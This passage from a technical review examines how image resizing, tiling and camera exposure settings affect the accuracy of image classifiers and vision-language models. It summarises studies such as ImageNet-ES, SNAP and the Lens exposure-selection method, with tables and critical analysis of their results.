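Resizing can differ between training and use even within one library. During training, the software usually cuts out a random region covering 8% to 100% of each picture's area and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. In use, it shrinks the whole picture until the short side measures 256 pixels, then takes the central 224 × 224. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) calculated how this difference affects the apparent size of objects.

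Let σ be the side of the random region as a fraction of the picture's side. Training enlarges the region to 224 pixels, so an object that takes up a fraction w of the picture's width becomes 224w ÷ σ pixels wide. In use, it is 256w pixels wide. Therefore

size in use ÷ size in training = σ × 256 ÷ 224

The average σ is about 0.71, which makes the ratio about 0.8. For the smallest regions, the ratio is about a third. The classifier therefore trains on objects that look larger than the ones it has to label in use.

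Using larger crops at test time corrects the mismatch with training. ResNet-50, trained at 224 pixels, was 77.0% accurate on 224-pixel crops and 78.4% on 288-pixel crops. At 448 pixels, accuracy fell to 76.6% because the final averaging layer produces values unlike those in training. Touvron and colleagues fixed this by briefly retraining the last layers on larger crops, which raised accuracy to 79.0% at 384 pixels. Training the whole network at 384 pixels took more than twice as long and reached only 78.2%. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that combining larger test images with this retraining helped across many models and training sets.

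Touvron and colleagues also increased the crop size one pixel at a time. Accuracy jumped up and down, with drops at multiples of 32, where the last feature map changes size. They therefore used only multiples of 32 in their other experiments.

### Detail lost before the model receives the photo

Most current VLMs accept pictures of many sizes, up to a limit. The software converts each picture into *tokens*, the units the language model receives, and often shrinks large pictures first. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured how much detail survives in seven models.

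In their first test, each image showed a random five-character code on a grey background, in letters 4 to 128 pixels tall. The images ranged from 1024 × 768 to 8000 × 6000 pixels. The table gives the letter height at which a model reads half the codes correctly, using the service's default setting or an equivalent one.

| Model | What it receives from a 4000 × 3000 photo | Readable height, 1024-pixel image | Readable height, 8000-pixel image |
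|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2212 × 1659 | 4.7 pixels | 14.4 pixels |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2212 × 1659 | 4.2 pixels | 12.0 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 2,300 pixels wide (estimate) | 4.2 pixels | 13.2 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | full size | 4.3 pixels | image rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4000 × 3008 | 5.4 pixels | 15.1 pixels |

For Claude, shrinking explains most of the increase. An older setting leaves the largest image with 1.74 times fewer pixels per side, so letters should need to be 1.74 times taller. The measured ratios were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, but both were only about 1.55 on the next smaller image.

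Shrinking cannot be the only cause, however. Qwen's host doesn't shrink the 1024-pixel or 4096-pixel images, but Qwen's readable height still grew from 5.4 pixels on the smaller images to 9.0 pixels on the larger ones.

The second test used 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. Vohra and Xu sent each photograph whole, then as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. Tiles raised accuracy from 72.4% to 83.5% for Sonnet and from 68.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, mainly because the service had rejected 215 of the whole photographs as too large, and each rejection counted as a wrong answer.

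Tiles restore detail lost in resizing, but they also make the object fill more of each image. On the 304 photographs that Claude received at full size, tiles had no lost detail to restore but still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. On the 297 photographs that the service shrank, they added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet. If the two groups of questions were otherwise alike, restoring detail would account for about 12 of Sonnet's 17 points but only about 5 of Haiku's. The groups contain different kinds of photographs, so this is a rough estimate.

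A user may not notice the missing detail, because a model can still answer confidently without it. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly from tiles of a photograph but not from the whole photograph. Gemini models gave a wrong answer with high stated confidence in 43% to 48% of these cases, and Claude models did so in 5% to 9%. In most other cases, the models answered that they could not tell or stated low confidence.

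### Changes in how the software divides the picture

A picture can also reach the model in a different arrangement without losing detail. In many VLMs, the picture's height and width determine the number of tiles or the grid of tokens, and both change in jumps. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one pixel of height made the difference between four tiles and two in MiniCPM-V-4.5. The model was asked for a number printed below a name, and its answer changed from "24" to "1".

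Lin and colleagues tested seven open models on four sets of questions about photographs, signs, documents and charts. They made two pairs of images from each picture. The images in each pair differed by one pixel in height or width, but only one pair crossed a size at which the arrangement changes. For each kind of pair, they measured instability, which is how often a model answered correctly for one image and incorrectly for the other.

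Instability was 5.6 percentage points higher on average for the pairs that crossed such a size. The difference was largest for documents (7.3 points) and smallest for general photographs (3.8). Two of the models had only 22 to 95 pictures per question set, so their individual results are uncertain.

Resizing by a pixel also changes the image slightly. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues kept the image fixed and forced the model to use the other arrangement. In the four models they tested this way, switching the arrangement changed whether the model was correct more often than changing the image under a fixed arrangement did, by 3.6 to 7.9 points.

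Fewer tiles can also mean less detail, so even this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of layout from that of lost detail. To help separate them, Lin and colleagues collected 300 errors that disappeared when they switched the arrangement. They then gave the model the same visual input that had led to each error and told it which part of the image to read. It transcribed the right information completely in 178 cases (59%), so the detail was still there and the model had failed to use it. The other 122 may involve lost detail.

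Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, avoided removing detail in the first place. They either placed each picture on a larger white canvas, which leaves its pixels unchanged, or enlarged it by bicubic resizing. They tested ten open models on 1,000 questions and measured how many originally correct answers stayed correct, averaged over several sizes. (Some models shrink very large inputs again, so detail can still be lost at the upper end.)

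| Model | White added in one direction | White added in both directions | Picture enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84% | 87% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 57% | 72% | 78% |
| Pixtral-12B | 52% | 71% | 89% |

These figures are for pictures in the centre of the canvas. Adding white in both directions created more tokens but did less harm than adding it in one direction, which made the canvas long and narrow. Schild and de Melo conclude that unusual proportions, which disrupt how a model represents position, do more harm than extra empty tokens. Pixtral handled enlargement well and narrow canvases badly, while Qwen3-VL-8B did the opposite, so a test with only one kind of change can miss a model's main weakness.

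Schild and de Melo also argue that few wrong answers reflect a real inability to answer. Llama-3.2 originally got about half the questions wrong, but only 11.4% wrong under every condition. They probably overstate this, because a model that guesses between a few options will sometimes be right if it gets many attempts.

All photographs from one phone at one setting have the same size, so the software normally divides them into tiles in the same way. The tiling can change when someone crops a photograph, turns the phone sideways or switches to a phone with a different picture size. A comparison of two phones through a VLM can therefore mix the effects of the cameras and the tiling.

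### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to use the same decoder, resizer and settings in the finished product as in training. For the ResNet-50 trained with Pillow bilinear, this avoids losses of up to 4.5 points. Resizing methods with the same name can produce different pixel values, so developers need to compare the output of both programs on the same file. If the target chip can't run the original code, they can retrain the network with the code the chip does run.

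For VLMs, Lin and colleagues forced both images of a pair into the same arrangement, which cut instability by 3.3 to 9.0 points. Always using the larger number of tiles or tokens changed accuracy by −0.02 to +3.0 points and used 3% to 44% more image tokens. Telling the model what to read was a less practical remedy. Asking it to check its answer corrected only 18.5% of the errors in which the information was still readable, and the methods that corrected up to 97% relied on human annotations.

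When a service removes detail from a photograph, users can send enlarged parts of it. Vohra and Xu had the model name the region it needed, then sent that region from the original file. This method used about 40% as many image tokens as sending nine tiles. Compared with tiles, it was 2.5 points more accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 2.5 points less accurate for Sonnet. For Claude, sending tiles only when the model gave an unsure reply resulted in accuracy within 1.4 points of always sending them.

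Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a randomly chosen resizer at each step. Its accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% under all six resizers, compared with 72.1% to 76.6% for the network trained only with Pillow bilinear. Mixing decoders kept accuracy between 76.4% and 76.5%. They tested only with the resizers and decoders used in training, so these results don't show how accurate the network would be with others.

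General robustness methods did worse. Wang and colleagues also tested adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it. The strongest version narrowed the range of ResNet-50's accuracy across resizers from 5 points to 1, but lowered its accuracy with Pillow bilinear from 75.6% to 53.1%. *SysNoise* tested adapting networks to the new pictures during use, which increased ResNet-50's average accuracy loss from a changed resizer from 0.8 to 4.7 points.

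**Learned resizers.** *Learning to Resize Images for Computer Vision Tasks* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2021) replaced the fixed resizing formula with a small network trained together with the classifier. The network has about 12,000 parameters, and its output may look oversharpened to people. The table compares error rates on ImageNet when the classifier receives 224 × 224 pixel images.

| Classifier | Error with bilinear resizing | Error with the best learned resizer |
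|---|---|---|
| Inception-v2 | 26.7% | 24.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 33.1% | 29.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.7% | 23.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 29.5% | 28.4% |

Better resizing explains only part of the improvement. Inception-v2's error fell to 24.1% even when the learned resizer's input and output were both 224 pixels, so most of that gain must come from the extra layers or the additional training. For MobileNet-v2, ordinary bilinear resizing to 320 pixels gave 27.2% error with about half the computation.

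A learned resizer also suits only the classifier it was trained with. Talebi and Milanfar report that accuracy mostly fell when they combined it with another classifier, unless they trained the two together for about four more passes through the data. The resizing software must still match between training and use, because an ordinary resizer first brings every picture to a fixed size.

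## Photographs taken in the laboratory under varied light and exposure

A dimmer lamp or a longer exposure changes what the sensor records before the camera saves a file. Matching the software between training and use does not prevent such changes. To measure their effect, researchers photograph the same subject many times in a dark room, where they control the lamps and camera settings.

### ImageNet-ES: pictures on a screen

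Baek and colleagues built the ImageNet-ES collection from 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 200 categories. They showed the pictures on a 55-inch television in a small room lined with blackout fabric and photographed them with a Canon EOS RP from one metre away.

Half of the pictures form a test set. The camera photographed each of these at 27 manual settings, which combine three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 s) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). The other half form a validation set for development, with 64 manual settings. The camera also took five shots of every picture on auto exposure. Baek and colleagues ran the whole series twice, with two ceiling lamps on and then off:

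1,000 × 2 × (27 + 5) + 1,000 × 2 × (64 + 5) = 202,000 photographs

They tested 11 models, all from 2023 or earlier. The table shows top-1 accuracy for six of them on the test set, where random guessing would give 0.5%.

| Model | Parameters | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network | 5 million | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
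| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 87.6% | 41.1% | 54.3% | 83.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP, huge | 632 million | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2, giant | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

At the best setting, OpenCLIP was as accurate as it was on the original files, and ResNet-50 lost only six points. Photographing a screen therefore reduces accuracy little by itself, and most of the loss at other settings comes from the exposure.

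Auto exposure gave surprisingly low scores. Eight of the 11 models did worse with it than on average across the manual settings, even though some of those settings produce almost entirely white photographs. This fits Baek and colleagues' warning that auto exposure may not suit classifiers, but the camera may also have overexposed the photographs. It measured light across the whole frame, and dark surroundings next to a bright picture would lead it to overexpose. The detailed results in Baek and colleagues' supplement fit this explanation. With the lamps on, every model's accuracy under auto exposure lies between its accuracies at the same two manual settings, both roughly four to five stops brighter than the setting at which ResNet-50 did best.

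### Accuracy over 17 stops

The brightest manual setting gives 64 × 250 × (16 ÷ 5)² ≈ 164,000 times the exposure of the darkest, a difference of 17.3 stops. The table lists some of the published results for photographs taken with the lamps on, ordered by exposure.

| Setting | Stops above the darkest | ResNet-50 | SwinV2-B | DINOv2, giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 250, 1/1000 s, f/16 | 0 | 1.6% | 9.7% | 44.6% |
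| ISO 2,000, 1/1000 s, f/16 | 3.0 | 33.5% | 62.2% | 84.7% |
| ISO 2,000, 1/1000 s, f/9 | 4.7 | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.2% |
| ISO 16,000, 1/1000 s, f/9 | 7.7 | 79.3% | 86.6% | 93.7% |
| ISO 250, 1/4 s, f/9 | 9.6 | 71.8% | 86.6% | 93.5% |
| ISO 16,000, 1/60 s, f/9 | 11.7 | 40.8% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| ISO 16,000, 1/4 s, f/16 | 14.0 | 9.5% | 23.1% | 48.8% |
| ISO 16,000, 1/4 s, f/5 | 17.3 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

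ResNet-50's accuracy stays within ten percentage points of its best over about five stops of exposure, and DINOv2's does so over almost nine. The two models differ much more in robustness to exposure than in accuracy on good photographs.

At the brightest setting, every model scores close to chance, while at the darkest DINOv2 still recognises 45% of the pictures. But the brightest setting is about ten stops from the best exposure and the darkest only about seven, so these scores don't show that overexposure is worse. At seven stops too bright, DINOv2 scores 49%, close to its 45% at seven stops too dark. ResNet-50 does worse on the dark pictures, scoring 1.6% compared with 9.5% at seven stops too bright.

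Comparing two of the settings gives a rough estimate of the effect of noise. A photograph taken at ISO 16,000, 1/1000 s and f/16 has almost the same brightness as one taken at ISO 250, 1/60 s and f/9, but the sensor receives 53 times less light. ResNet-50's accuracy was 73.5% at the first setting and 78.1% at the second, and DINOv2's was 92.1% and 94.0%. The screen is flat and the picture doesn't move, so depth of focus and motion blur can't explain much of the difference. Noise seems to lower accuracy by a few points here, far less than a badly wrong exposure does.

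Switching the lamps on or off barely changed average accuracy over all manual settings, because lamplight raised accuracy on the darkest photographs and lowered it on those that were already too bright. On the darkest photographs, DINOv2's accuracy was 44.6% with the lamps on and 26.4% with them off. At ISO 16,000, 1/4 s and f/16, where the photographs were already too bright, its accuracy was 48.8% with the lamps on and 61.9% with them off.

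### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Software that could detect an unreliable photograph could prompt the user for another. Researchers have developed *out-of-distribution detectors* for a related purpose. These score each picture by how closely it resembles the training data, and the software rejects pictures that score below a threshold.

Baek and colleagues tested five detectors with EfficientNet-B0. The scores clearly separated ordinary ImageNet pictures from close-ups of textures, which belong to none of the categories. Scores for the ImageNet-ES photographs were spread all the way from clearly familiar to clearly unfamiliar, so no threshold could sort them cleanly. It isn't obvious which group they belong in, since they show familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions.

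Baek and colleagues therefore also applied a more practical standard, under which a detector should accept the photographs that the classifier labels correctly and reject the others. The oldest method, from 2017, uses the probability of the classifier's top label. It separated correct from incorrect labels better than ViM, a 2022 method based on the network's internal features. ViM's scores rose sharply at the settings where accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many photographs that the classifier got wrong.

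Baek and colleagues explain that ViM detects features absent from the training pictures. A photograph of a strange object contains such features, but a badly exposed photograph of a dog contains only familiar ones in unusual proportions. Bad exposure usually lowers the classifier's confidence, which is why the older method works better on these photographs. The pattern was similar with three other networks. The result suggests that testing a detector only on strange objects is not enough. These detectors date from 2024 or earlier.

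### ImageNet-ES Diverse: prints under six kinds of light

In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced the screen with prints to test objects that only reflect light. They printed the 1,000 test pictures at 600 dots per inch on A4 sheets of PVC, which they chose because it resists glare and creasing. Magnets held each sheet to a board 28 cm from the camera.

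The researchers also used six lighting conditions, which vary the brightness of a left and a right lamp. They left out complete darkness, which would have produced only black pictures. Each lighting condition used the same 27 manual settings and five automatic shots as before, so the collection has 1,000 × 6 × 32 = 192,000 photographs.

Accuracy averaged 21.4% over 12 model versions and all manual settings, compared with 65.6% on the ImageNet-ES test set. A likely reason is that the settings suit a bright screen better than a print under a lamp. Baek and colleagues note that fast shutter speeds gave good photographs of the screen but poor ones of the same picture in print.

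The prints also lose detail. In the 20 examples that Yuan and colleagues examined, the released photographs are only a little over half as wide, in pixels, as the original files. The discussion of camera control covers their objections to what the collection shows about that method. Collections like these are expensive to make, and *ImageNet-sES* (Kim, Baek and Kim, 2026) instead trains networks to imitate the photographs.

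### SNAP: real objects

For SNAP, which they released in May 2025, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed real objects rather than screens or prints. The objects came from ten ImageNet categories: backpacks, ties, water bottles, cups, laptops, computer mice, remote controls, keyboards, mobile phones and comic books. Each category has ten scenes, and each scene shows two to five different objects of the same kind on a table covered with grey cloth.

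Kotseruba and Tsotsos put a Canon EOS Rebel T7 on a tripod in a blacked-out room, with an LED panel on either side of the table. They used two light levels, 1,000 and 10 lux, and set the white balance by hand for each. A laptop then ran the camera through every combination of 18 shutter times (1/4000 to 30 s), seven ISO values (100 to 6,400) and five apertures (f/5.6 to f/22). Each run covered 630 settings at one light level and took 40 to 60 minutes.

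Many of these settings produce useless photographs, such as a 30-second exposure in bright light. Kotseruba and Tsotsos discarded photographs in which more than 95% of the pixels were completely black or completely white. That left 37,558, or about 376 per scene.

The 23 classifiers tested on SNAP ranged from VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to large CLIP-style networks. Although the scenes are simple, only two models, both CLIP-style vision transformers, were about as accurate on SNAP as on ImageNet. The others were between 10 and 50 percentage points less accurate.

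Accuracy was highest within about two stops of the camera's automatic exposure, which Kotseruba and Tsotsos treat as the best, and fell on both sides. Underexposure reduced accuracy more than overexposure. This may be because the photographed objects included keyboards, remote controls and phones, many of which are dark, and a dark object can still stand out when overexposure turns the background white. But the 16 object detectors in the same study, which also have to locate each object, did worse on overexposed photographs than on underexposed ones.

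Every model that averaged more than 80% accuracy had at least 200 million parameters and had trained on at least 400 million pictures. Design mattered less than size and training data. A vision transformer and the much older VGG-16 did about equally well when both had trained only on ImageNet. Large models also coped better with extreme exposures. The largest ConvNeXt, trained on two billion captioned pictures, correctly classified over 70% of photographs both at five stops too dark and at eight stops too bright.

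The model was trained on pictures altered only by cropping them and erasing parts, with no artificial changes in brightness. Kotseruba and Tsotsos link its robustness to the wider range of exposures in its training pictures. That is plausible, but the model is also larger than most of the others, and their experiment can't separate the two causes.

Some classifiers gave inconsistent answers across near-identical photographs. Parameter sensitivity, the share of sets of such photographs that a model mostly gets wrong, exceeded 20% for some classifiers and remained high even when the photographs were well exposed.

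### Labels and old phones

Light and exposure account for only part of the losses of 10 to 50 points. ImageNet has separate labels for "cup" and "coffee mug" and for "laptop" and "notebook", but its pictures don't follow the distinction consistently. Most classifiers labeled SNAP's cups as "coffee mug" and its laptops as "notebook". Kotseruba and Tsotsos accepted both answers, which removes this problem from their results.

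The problem with phones was harder to remove. Most ImageNet pictures are from before 2009, so the telephones in them have keypads or fold shut, but the "iPod" category contains devices that look much like a modern phone. Many models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the phones and often labelled them iPods. Even the largest ConvNeXt, fine-tuned on ImageNet after its initial training, reached only 53%. CLIP-style models without this fine-tuning labelled the phones correctly.

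Phones make up a tenth of the scenes, so the effect on a model's average can be substantial. If a model recognises 85% of everything else but only 25% of the phones, its average is

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 25% = 79%

which is six points lower than without the dated labels.

Comparing a model's accuracy at different exposures measures the effect of exposure more cleanly, because the objects and accepted labels stay the same. On photographs within two stops of the best exposure, eight of the ten best models equalled or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy, so bad exposure accounts for essentially all of their lost accuracy. Weaker models fell short of their ImageNet accuracy even at these exposures, and some of that shortfall must come from the labels, the dated pictures or other differences between SNAP and ImageNet.

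### How a model can read a black picture

A photograph that looks black on a monitor usually still has detail in its pixel values. In a well-exposed picture with the standard brightness curve for image files, a grey surface might have a pixel value of about 118 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a surface that reflects half as much light would have a value of about 85. If the exposure is five stops lower, the camera records 1/32 as much light from each surface, and the values fall to about 17 and 9.

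| | Lighter surface | Darker surface | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well exposed | 118 | 85 | 33 |
| Five stops darker | 17 | 9 | 8 |

(Real cameras usually add contrast, which makes dark areas darker still.)

Pixel values of 17 and 9 both look nearly black on most screens, but a classifier receives the numbers and can use the difference between them. ConvNeXt and most vision transformers also rescale their internal values separately for each picture, which can strengthen faint contrasts. A person could do something similar by raising the brightness in a photo editor.

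As the light falls, a photograph loses detail because more shades round to the same value and noise hides the remaining differences. Overexposure removes detail from the brightest surfaces by recording them all as 255. The rule for discarding photographs also helps the models, because it removes those with almost no detail left.

### People and models compared

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also showed 43 people, aged 20 to 67, 200 photographs each, for a total of 8,600. The participants sat in a dark room, 60 cm from a calibrated monitor. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking image for another 200. The participants then said what kind of object they had seen or how many there were, choosing from a list for one of these questions and typing their own answer for the other.

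Thirteen open VLMs, all from before 2025, received the same questions. The table gives average accuracy over both kinds of question.

| | All exposures | Best exposures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 89% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77% | 77–80% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 74% | 77–80% |
| VILA1.5-7B | 68% | 77–80% |

(Kotseruba and Tsotsos give the best-exposure scores of the three models as 80%, 78% and 77%, but don't clearly say which belongs to which.)

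The two columns rank people and models in opposite orders because people did very badly on dark photographs. When photographs were underexposed by more than about three stops, people could only guess, and many wrote that they couldn't see anything. On overexposed photographs, they remained accurate and beat nearly every VLM. The overall average depends on the share of dark photographs in the test. That share is large in SNAP, but auto exposure in ordinary use seldom produces a picture several stops too dark.

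People's nine-point lead in good light also depends on the type of question. When they chose the kind of object from a list, they scored 98.3%, but four VLMs scored higher. The human lead therefore comes from counting the objects or naming them without a list.

Part of the VLMs' drop in score at bad exposures may come from the format of their answers rather than from worse recognition. Strict scoring counts an answer as wrong if it doesn't follow the requested format, for example if it adds an explanation, and most of the VLMs gave longer answers when the exposure was poor. This matters less for DeepSeek-VL-7B and VILA, which almost always kept to the format.

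Kotseruba and Tsotsos chose the short viewing time because most of the networks they tested process a picture in one pass from input to output, while a person who keeps looking can use later stages of vision to re-examine earlier impressions. Limiting viewing to 200 milliseconds and using a mask largely prevents this. It also leaves people hardly any time to move their eyes, which makes it difficult to count five overlapping cups.

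The 89% therefore reflects what people recognized at a first glance. They would probably do better with unlimited time, so the test understates their advantage in good light. Their sharp drop in accuracy in the dark is also partly due to the procedure, because they couldn't brighten the monitor or let their eyes adjust to a single dim picture. The paper describes the mask shown after each photograph as noise in one place and as white in another. If it was white, the repeated flashes would have made it even harder for their eyes to adapt to the dark.

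Newer VLMs may handle these photographs better, but the brightness tests by Jung and colleagues can't show whether they do, because those tests changed the brightness of stored images by only about half a stop.

### One camera, a hundred scenes

SNAP's 37,558 photographs contain far less variety than the number suggests. If all photographs of a scene tended to be right or wrong together, the uncertainty would depend on the 100 scenes alone. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error would then be

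√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 4 percentage points

and differences of a few points between models could depend on which cups and keyboards happened to be on the table. Comparisons between exposures are more reliable, because every exposure level uses largely the same scenes. ImageNet-ES has ten times as many test subjects, from 200 categories, but all of them are flat.

Both studies used a single Canon camera, so neither shows how much the results depend on the lens, sensor or ISP. Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that phones and webcams would be more relevant to practical use but have settings that are harder to control. Their camera also changed exposure only in whole stops and couldn't open its aperture wider than f/5.6.

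The studio leaves out other common problems. Nothing in SNAP moves, so even a shutter time of several seconds causes no motion blur. The objects stand in their usual positions against a plain background, and the lamps stay in the same place, so the test varies the amount of light but not the direction of the shadows. These simplifications make the photographs easier to classify, so accuracy at the same exposures would probably be lower in a cluttered room.

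## Choosing camera settings to suit the classifier

Because a badly chosen exposure lowers a classifier's accuracy so much, the camera could choose the exposure for the classifier instead of for a human viewer. A classifier works directly from pixel values, so it might be more accurate on a picture that looks too dark or too bright to a person. Baek and colleagues suggested this in 2024, when they built ImageNet-ES.

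Earlier work had already explored this idea. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) describes tests in which hand-designed vision algorithms had some of their worst results when the camera set its own exposure and amplification. In *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, Wu and Tsotsos (2017) photographed five objects under several light levels, with 64 combinations of shutter time and amplification. They used some of the photographs to find the best combination for each detector and light level, then tested it on the others. Switching from auto exposure to these settings raised the scores of two hand-designed detectors from 0.48 to 0.60 and from 0.38 to 0.51 (on a scale from 0 to 1). One of the two neural networks improved from 0.63 to 0.69, and the other stayed at about 0.6.

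### How Lens picks a photograph

Lens, which Baek and colleagues published in 2025 together with ImageNet-ES Diverse, needs no training and no light meter. It takes several photographs and lets the classifier's own confidence decide between them:

1. List the candidate settings. The experiments used the 27 manual settings of the ImageNet-ES test set.
2. Photograph the scene at all of these settings, or at a selection of them.
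3. Run the classifier on every photograph and note its confidence, which is the probability it gives to its top label.
4. Keep the photograph with the highest confidence and return its label.

If x(p) is the photograph taken at setting p, and P(c | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label c for image x, then

chosen setting = the p with the largest value of max P(c | x(p)), where the maximum is over all labels c

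The method never uses the correct label, so it can run on new scenes. The table compares its accuracy with that of auto exposure on the two collections. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

| Model | ImageNet-ES (screen), auto → Lens | ImageNet-ES Diverse (prints), auto → Lens |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 51.8% → 81.2% | 21.8% → 45.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.1% → 78.6% | 17.6% → 43.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 60.0% → 85.3% | 30.8% → 55.3% |
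| OpenCLIP, huge | 79.0% → 93.0% | 45.5% → 74.4% |
| DINOv2, giant | 84.3% → 93.1% | 62.8% → 82.9% |
| Average of 12 configurations | 59.8% → 85.6% | 34.2% → 59.8% |

These large gains depend on how badly auto exposure did. On ImageNet-ES, where auto exposure probably overexposed the screen, a single manual setting chosen with hindsight for each model did slightly better than Lens with both ResNet-50 and DINOv2. On the prints, one fixed setting for all models and both collections averaged 58.3%, only 1.5 points less than Lens. Most of the improvement therefore comes from avoiding a bad exposure rather than from fitting the exposure to each picture.

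Taking 27 photographs also takes time. Baek and colleagues give a capture time of 2.41 seconds, or 0.16 seconds for the 18 settings with the shortest shutter times. Both figures equal the sum of the shutter times alone, with nine settings for each shutter time:

9 × (1/4 + 1/60 + 1/1000) ≈ 2.41 s and 9 × (1/60 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.16 s

They leave out the time a camera needs to change settings and to process and save each picture. With the Canon in the SNAP studio, a run of 630 settings took 40 to 60 minutes, and the shutter times account for about 36 of those minutes. The remainder is 0.4 to 2.3 seconds per photograph, so 27 shots would take at least 13 seconds. A camera built for fast switching would need less time.

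The quick version also works less well on prints, which need more light than a screen. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy with the 18 fastest settings was 78.6% on the screen, about the same as with all 27, but on the prints it fell from 39.6% to 31.4%. (This was a slightly different version of the network from the one in the table.)

### Voting over several photographs

A classifier can be confident and wrong. Suppose it labels three photographs of a dog as "dog" with 55% confidence, "dog" with 50% and "cat" with 62%. Lens returns "cat", while a majority vote returns "dog".

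*Measurement Plasticity*, which first appeared in December 2025, uses such a vote. The paper describes its method as adaptation for VLMs, but it tested CLIP, which doesn't answer in text. The method has four steps:

1. Photograph the scene at 27 settings and make 64 versions of each photograph, the original and 63 random crops, some of them mirrored.
2. Compare each photograph's features in the first three layers of the network with typical values for ImageNet pictures, and keep the five photographs that match best.
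3. Of the resulting 320 versions, keep the nine with the lowest entropy, meaning the most certain predictions.
4. Return the label that most of these nine versions receive.

The paper's experiments with other ways to choose the photographs show which steps matter. Every row of the table uses a vote over the most certain versions, except the first, which uses no vote.

| Photographs used | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
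|---|---|---|
| One on auto exposure, no vote | 52.6% | 39.5% |
| The most confident one, as in Lens | 84.3% | 65.1% |
| Five at random | 86.5% | 61.9% |
| All 27 | 87.3% | 66.4% |
| The five most confident | 87.0% | 66.8% |
| The five most like ImageNet | 87.9% | 67.3% |

Voting over five photographs instead of one raises accuracy by about two points, and comparing them with ImageNet adds less than one more. Without this comparison, a vote drawn from all 27 photographs does nearly as well. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the complete method was only 0.7 points more accurate than Lens on the prints (40.1% against 39.5%).

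*Measurement Plasticity* and Lens come from the same group at Seoul National University, and both use the same two collections of photographs. If auto exposure did unusually badly in those collections, both papers overstate what a user would gain.

### New photographs of the same pictures

In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues published a test of this possibility. They randomly picked 20 of the 1,000 pictures in ImageNet-ES Diverse, reprinted them and photographed them with a Sony camera under five levels of light. They used the same 27 manual settings as before and also took three shots on auto exposure.

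The four sets of photographs combine two print sizes with two zoom positions. The small prints used one printer dot position per pixel, at 600 per inch, so a typical picture 500 pixels wide was about 2 cm wide. The large prints were 13 cm wide. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 model configurations. The "best fixed setting" is the manual setting with the highest average accuracy over all models, pictures and lights in a set. In the "best shot" column, a picture counts as correct if the model labels it correctly at at least one manual setting.

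| Photographs | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best shot | Average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% | 19.8% |
| Small prints, 28 mm | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% | 31.2% |
| Small prints, 70 mm | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% | 37.4% |
| Large prints, 28 mm | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% | 56.4% |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% | 58.9% |
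| Four real objects | 62.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 97.9% | 41.3% |

Lens's 21-point lead disappeared in all four new sets. Averaged across models, auto exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points, which is effectively a tie, since each of the 20 pictures is worth five points. In all four sets, EfficientNet-B0 did better with Lens and the giant DINOv2 did better with auto exposure.

However, the small sample can't explain why the lead vanished, because the lead is clear for the same 20 pictures in the original photographs. Lens was always within three points of the best fixed setting, in both the original and the new photographs. Auto exposure went from 23 points below the best fixed setting in the original photographs to about level with it in the new ones. Matching a fixed setting is a modest result for Lens, which can adapt to the light.

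Print size made the biggest difference to accuracy. Zooming in on a small print widened a typical picture in the photograph from about 310 to 840 pixels, far more than the 224 pixels that many classifiers receive, but raised accuracy by only seven points. Using large prints at the wider zoom raised it by another 25 points. The small prints must therefore have lost detail before they were photographed, probably because a printer needs several dots to mix one colour.

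### Why auto exposure may have failed

Yuan and colleagues suggest four possible reasons why auto exposure did so badly in ImageNet-ES Diverse.

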